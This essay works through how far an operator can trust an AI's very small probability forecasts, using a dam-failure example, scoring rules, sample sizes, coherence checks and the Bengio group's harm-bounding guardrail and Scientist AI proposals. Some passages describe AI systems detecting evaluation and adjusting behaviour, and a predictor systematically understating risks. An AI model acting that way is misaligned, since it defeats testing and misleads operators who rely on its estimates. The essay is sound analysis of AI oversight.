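When the AI reports a very small probability, a small doubt about its reliability can then affect the operator's probability more than the AI's estimate does. Suppose the AI puts the dam's chance of failure at 0.0005. The operator is 98% sure that the AI is reliable and, if it isn't, would use 0.05, the rate for dams in general. The operator's probability is 0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.0015, and about two thirds of it comes from the possibility that the AI is unreliable.

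### A precaution worth taking at one in a thousand

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 1,000 if the dam would otherwise have failed. It is worth taking when the chance of failure is above 0.001. Given the doubts just described, the operator would take the precaution, and would need to be about 99% sure of the AI before skipping it.

Now suppose the true chance is 0.002, but the operator trusts the AI's estimate of 0.0005 and skips the precaution. This saves 1 but adds an expected loss of 2, for a net expected loss of 1.

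The usual accuracy scores barely change. The AI's expected Brier score is 0.00000225 (0.0015²) worse than that of a forecaster who gives 0.002. The gap between the best language model and the superforecasters in October 2025 was about 9,000 times as large. On the logarithmic score, the expected difference is about 0.0013.

Suppose the operator makes many decisions of this kind and wants the average loss from bad advice to be at most 0.1, a tenth of the precaution's cost. The table shows how small the average error must be to guarantee that.

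| Measure | Error in the example | Average error that guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between forecast and true chance | 0.0015 | 0.0001 |
| Extra Brier penalty | 0.00000225 | 0.00000001 |
| Extra logarithmic penalty | 0.0013 | 0.0000048 |
| Arbitrage profit | Can be 0 | No level is enough |

The advice is wrong only if the forecast and the true chance lie on opposite sides of 0.001, and the loss is then at most 1,000 times the gap between them. That bound gives the first tolerance, and squaring that tolerance gives the second. The logarithmic tolerance is looser because that score penalizes the same gap more heavily near zero. No tolerance can be set for arbitrage profit, because an AI that is certain the dam will stand is perfectly coherent.

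Higher stakes shrink these tolerances. If failure meant a loss of a million and the precaution still meant a loss of 1, the average gap would have to be a thousand times smaller. The same scaling applies to decision-based measures such as Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss.

An operator who likes the accuracy standard can choose a more suitable score. Dorst and colleagues use strictly proper scores that put most of their weight on errors near one threshold. A cruder option is to score each forecast by the loss it would have caused the operator, which is 1 if it led to the precaution, 1,000 if it didn't and the dam failed, and 0 otherwise. The AI's forecast then has an average loss of 2, compared with 1 for the correct forecast.

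This is the strongest case for the accuracy standard here, because the score now measures what the operator cares about. But a score designed for one threshold may be useless to someone who uses another, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no single score protects every user. Luck has a large effect when the score depends on a few disasters. The operator would need outcomes for about 8,000 dams before the difference between 2 and 1 was twice the typical effect of luck.

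### How far a clean record goes

Calibration scores, like accuracy scores, compare the AI's probabilities with what happened. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues that calibration scores are a flawed guide to how rational past judgements were, but a great guide to how wrong they were. The operator needs to know how wrong the AI's judgements were, but for rare events that information takes a long time to collect.

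Suppose n comparable dams all survive the year. If each dam fails independently with probability p, the probability that all n survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. The operator can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this less than 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the largest p the operator can't reject is about 3/n. The operator would therefore need about 3,000 dams with no failures to support a failure probability of 0.001.

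Even a good AI may not get a record of 3,000 dams without a failure. If each dam's true chance of failure is 0.0005, the probability that all 3,000 survive is only 22%. After one failure, the operator needs about 4,700 dams to support the same bound.

The calculation also assumes that the dams fail independently. If each river has ten dams that survive or fail together, 3,000 dams provide only 300 independent cases. The bound is then 0.01, ten times too high to justify skipping the precaution.

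Engineers can sometimes support a lower figure by calculating the loads a dam can bear. But the operator is then trusting the engineers' model, and the AI's record adds little.

### Which cases are comparable?

Suppose the operator has found 3,000 dams with no failures, and 300 of them are old earth dams like the operator's own. The bound on the failure rate is 0.001 for the whole collection and 0.01 for the old earth dams, and both calculations are correct. If only old earth dams fail, and 1% of them fail each year, the rate for the whole collection is 0.001, so the larger sample doesn't show that the operator's dam is safe.

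A narrower group makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them. If the operator counts only dams of the same age, material, height and geology, the only case left may be the dam itself.

One could instead group all the questions to which the AI gave a probability of about 0.0005. That group may include very easy questions. For example, the chance that eleven tosses of a fair coin all land heads is 1 in 2,048, or about 0.0005. An AI could therefore build an excellent record at that probability without knowing anything about dams.

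The same problem arises when the tested questions differ from the ones that matter. If no type of case is more than k times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use can be at most k times the rate in testing. Old earth dams were a tenth of the sample, so when the only question is about one of them, k is 10 and the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.01. If the sample had included none, there would be no bound, as is often the case for questions about unprecedented disasters.

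So far we have assumed that the AI answers tested and untested questions in the same way, but it may not. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

A tester can make this harder by collecting answers about many dams before choosing at random which ones to check. Suppose engineers can examine a dam closely enough to recognise a badly understated risk. If the AI understated the risk that badly for 10% of the dams, a random check of 30 would find at least one of them 96% of the time. But this works only if every answer has a chance of being checked. An AI may be able to tell from a question that it concerns something nobody can examine, and a perfect record on other questions then doesn't limit how wrong its answer could be.

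### Using coherence when there are no outcomes

An operator can run coherence checks on the exact question they care about, before anything happens. The simplest use is to expose an unreliable answer. Suppose the AI gives the dam a 0.0005 chance of failing but, in a separate session, a 0.998 chance of surviving, which implies a 0.002 chance of failing. These answers lead to opposite decisions, so the operator knows that at least one of them is not good enough to act on.

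The inconsistency would barely register on the standard measures. The arbitrage profit is 0.00075, and the logarithmic measure is about 0.0005, a twentieth of the level that Paleka and colleagues count as inconsistent. Even the most coherent of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested had an average arbitrage profit of 0.002 on questions about stock returns. For a high-stakes decision, it makes more sense to look for related answers on opposite sides of the decision threshold than to rely on the size of the profit.

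A second use is to connect an uncheckable claim to checkable ones. Suppose the dam fails only if an extreme flood arrives while its spillway gate is jammed. The AI gives the flood a probability of 0.01 and a jam a probability of 0.05, and long records from other rivers and gates support both figures. Multiplying them gives 0.0005, the AI's figure for failure.

The multiplication is valid only if floods don't make jams more likely. The laws of probability allow any chance of failure from 0 to 0.01, depending on how often the gate jams during extreme floods. If debris jams the gate in 20% of those floods, the chance of failure is 0.002.

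So the checks show which further fact the 0.0005 depends on, but they don't confirm the figure itself. To be coherent, the AI must also give a jam during an extreme flood a probability of 0.05. If similar gates had come through 29 extreme floods without jamming, the operator could be 95% confident that the jam rate during floods was below 0.1, and therefore that the chance of failure was below 0.001. Records of 29 floods are far easier to find than records of 3,000 comparable dams. The argument still depends on the flood figure being right, the other gates being similar, and there being no other way for the dam to fail.

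Coherence can also show that an unverifiable answer is wrong. Suppose an earthquake could also make the dam fail, and the chance of a large enough one, estimated from good records, is 0.0015. The total chance of failure can't be lower than that, so the AI's 0.0005 is too low, and the records alone are enough to justify the precaution.

When there are more claims, a linear program like the one for arbitrage profit can find the smallest and largest chance of failure consistent with the verified figures. If the largest is below 0.001, the operator can skip the precaution, and if the smallest is above 0.001, the operator should take it. Often the range includes 0.001, as in the gate example, so these bounds don't settle the decision.

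Coherence is therefore useful because evidence about claims people can check also constrains an AI's answers on claims they can't. An AI that understates the risk of a disaster must also understate related risks or contradict itself. But this helps only if people have verified some of the related claims, because otherwise the AI can understate all the risks and remain coherent. Andrews and Sarkar found that more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but that is evidence about models in general, and it doesn't show whether 0.0005 or 0.002 is the better estimate for this dam. A logical inductor's guarantee doesn't help either, because it applies only in the long run and is compatible with any answer to a single question.

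### Would a range be better than a number?

An AI could report a range, such as 0.0005 to 0.002, to show how much its evidence leaves open. The operator could then see that the evidence doesn't settle the decision, which they couldn't tell from a single figure of 0.0005.

The operator still needs a rule for acting on the range. A cautious rule is to take the precaution whenever the upper end is above 0.001. Another is to choose the action with the smaller maximum regret. For the range from 0.0005 to 0.002, an unnecessary precaution wastes at most 0.5 in expectation, while skipping a necessary one loses up to 1, so the operator takes the precaution under either rule. For a range from 0.0001 to 0.0015, the figures are 0.9 and 0.5, so the operator takes the precaution under the cautious rule but skips it under the regret rule.

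Caution is expensive if the ranges are wide. An operator who faces 1,000 such choices, each with a true chance of loss of 0.0001, would spend 1,000 on precautions to avert an expected loss of 100. If an AI reported "0 to 1" every time, an operator who followed the cautious rule would take every suggested precaution.

A range with an upper end of 0.001 needs the same 3,000 clean cases as a single forecast of 0.001, unless the operator can support that upper end through related claims. The advantage of a range is that an AI can make it wide to show that it has little evidence, provided that its training or its users reward it for keeping ranges narrow when the evidence allows.

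### Safety that depends on an AI's probability of harm

Some researchers want to use an AI's probabilities to decide what other AIs may do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if an upper bound on its probability of harm is too high. The bound comes from a system that considers many theories of the world and updates their probabilities as data arrive.

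They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their opinions could outvote the one who correctly foresees harm. Using the most pessimistic opinion would be safe, but would give an implausible theory as much influence as a plausible one. Their compromise is to multiply each theory's current probability by the chance of harm it predicts, find the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's prediction. For example:

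| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0003 | 0.00027 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.00018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00030 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, 0.00075, so an operator with a threshold of 0.001 would allow the action. The cautious method selects theory C and uses 0.03, so it blocks the action.

If the data are independent draws from a fixed source and the true theory starts with nonzero probability, it eventually becomes the most probable theory. From then on, the bound is valid. The selected theory's probability multiplied by its predicted chance of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Since the selected theory is no more probable than the true one, it must predict at least as high a chance of harm.

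The theorem guarantees the bound only eventually, which is a serious limitation for a single decision. Suppose a little more data lowers the probability of C from 0.010 to 0.008 and raises A's to 0.902. A now has the largest product, and the bound falls from 0.03 to 0.0003. If C is true, the bound is too low by a factor of 100. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the true theory isn't yet the most probable, and nobody can tell from the table whether that point has come. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for data that aren't independent, and note a general trade-off between how tight a bound is and how likely it is to hold. They leave finding a source of data about harm to future work.

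In a 2026 paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop a related proposal, Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor trained to approximate the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would assign given the available data. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. Because the guardrail compares the logarithms of the odds, it treats a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 as about as serious as any other doubling of a small risk.

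One of the paper's goals, epistemic caution, closely fits the dam example. With a tolerance of 0.001, the predictor fails if it assigns a claim a probability below 0.0005 when the ideal probability is above 0.001, or makes the equivalent mistake near certainty. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues.

But the proof assumes that the predictor's answers approach the ideal ones on nearly all the questions people will ask it. Every failure involves a gap of more than 0.0005, so the result follows almost immediately from the assumption. The result is also about typical questions, and the paper acknowledges that a predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on rare ones. It suggests wide intervals where safety is critical. A question about an unusual dam could easily be one of the rare ones.

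The paper's main safety theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically understates risks. It bounds the probability of this by multiplying two numbers. The first is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. The second is how much training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could increase it a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. The paper argues that both numbers are small but doesn't measure them. Its main reason is that a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm consistently across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that.

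This argument is more persuasive about a long deception than about a single answer. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, states in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the safety case doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger systems built around the predictor. It says the case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said the system was still being built.

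The theorem also measures danger by the ideal probabilities, which can be wrong if the data lack the relevant facts. If the data contain no record of gates jamming during floods, a perfectly honest predictor could give the dam a 0.0005 chance of failing, and the guardrail would let the answer through.
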